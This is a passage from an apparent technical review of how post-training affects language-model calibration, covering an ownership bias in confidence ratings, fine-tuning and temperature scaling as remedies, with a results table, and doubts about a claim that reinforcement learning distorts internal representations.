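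Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test the base models with the template, so one of the four combinations is missing. Without it, we can't tell whether the template makes any model more confident or only those trained to use it. The wording of the prompt also changed slightly along with the template.

They then showed each instruct model an answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. A sycophantic model would be expected to do the reverse and have more confidence in the user's answer.

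They call this an ownership bias and recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. This reduced average ECE by 10 to 26 points. However, they asked about all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will reduce ECE. They don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear that the change improves how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Some prompts also changed "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for part of the effect.

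Format can't explain most of the damage, but it can distort a comparison between stages. An investigator should use the same format for every checkpoint and, ideally, repeat the measurement with a second format.

### Whether the damage is reversible

If a little further training restores calibration, the earlier stages probably didn't destroy much of what the model needs to judge its answers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried such training on four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

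Xiao and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence comes from preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference training can continue until the model favours that response almost every time. They suggest that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. They didn't vary the preference training to test this.

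For their main remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, they trained each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the right letter as the target. Adding a penalty for calibration error made little difference, so the results are for ordinary SFT. The training probably works because the usual loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. The loss is 4.6 nats when the model gives the right option a probability of 1%, and 1.4 nats when that probability is 25%.

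The comparison method was temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits (its raw scores for the options) by a single number before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 2, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes 81% to 19%. The order of the options stays the same. The table shows ECE for the model's chosen answer, first on questions from the same three datasets as the training questions, then on ARC-Challenge, a separate science test.

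| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

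Fine-tuning removed 65 to 88% of the error on the familiar datasets and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Most of the damage is therefore reversible, at least on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling with a single temperature removed 42 to 60% of the error, so much of the damage seems to be a shift in scale. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for two of the four models, and it takes much less compute.

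Xiao and colleagues also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict once accuracy passes a certain threshold. Their evidence comes from a heavier version of the fine-tuning that also trains on the question text. It raised Tülu 3's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 0.090, even with the calibration penalty. However, the heavier version was no more accurate than the lighter one on ARC-Challenge, so the model may simply have overfit the three familiar datasets.

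Tülu 3 illustrates that one kind of confidence can be a poor guide to another. Its final version almost never repeated itself in Liu's test, but its DPO version had one of the two highest calibration errors here. The two tests used different checkpoints and question formats, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who had checked only for variety would have missed the overconfidence.

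The damage from reinforcement learning may be harder to repair afterwards. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether their GRPO model's answers were right, but its AUROC was only 0.575. They conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations. But the classifier saw only token probabilities, and the model's own token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.749, so a poorly trained classifier is a likelier explanation. Comparing probes trained on the model's activations from before and after reinforcement learning would test their claim directly.
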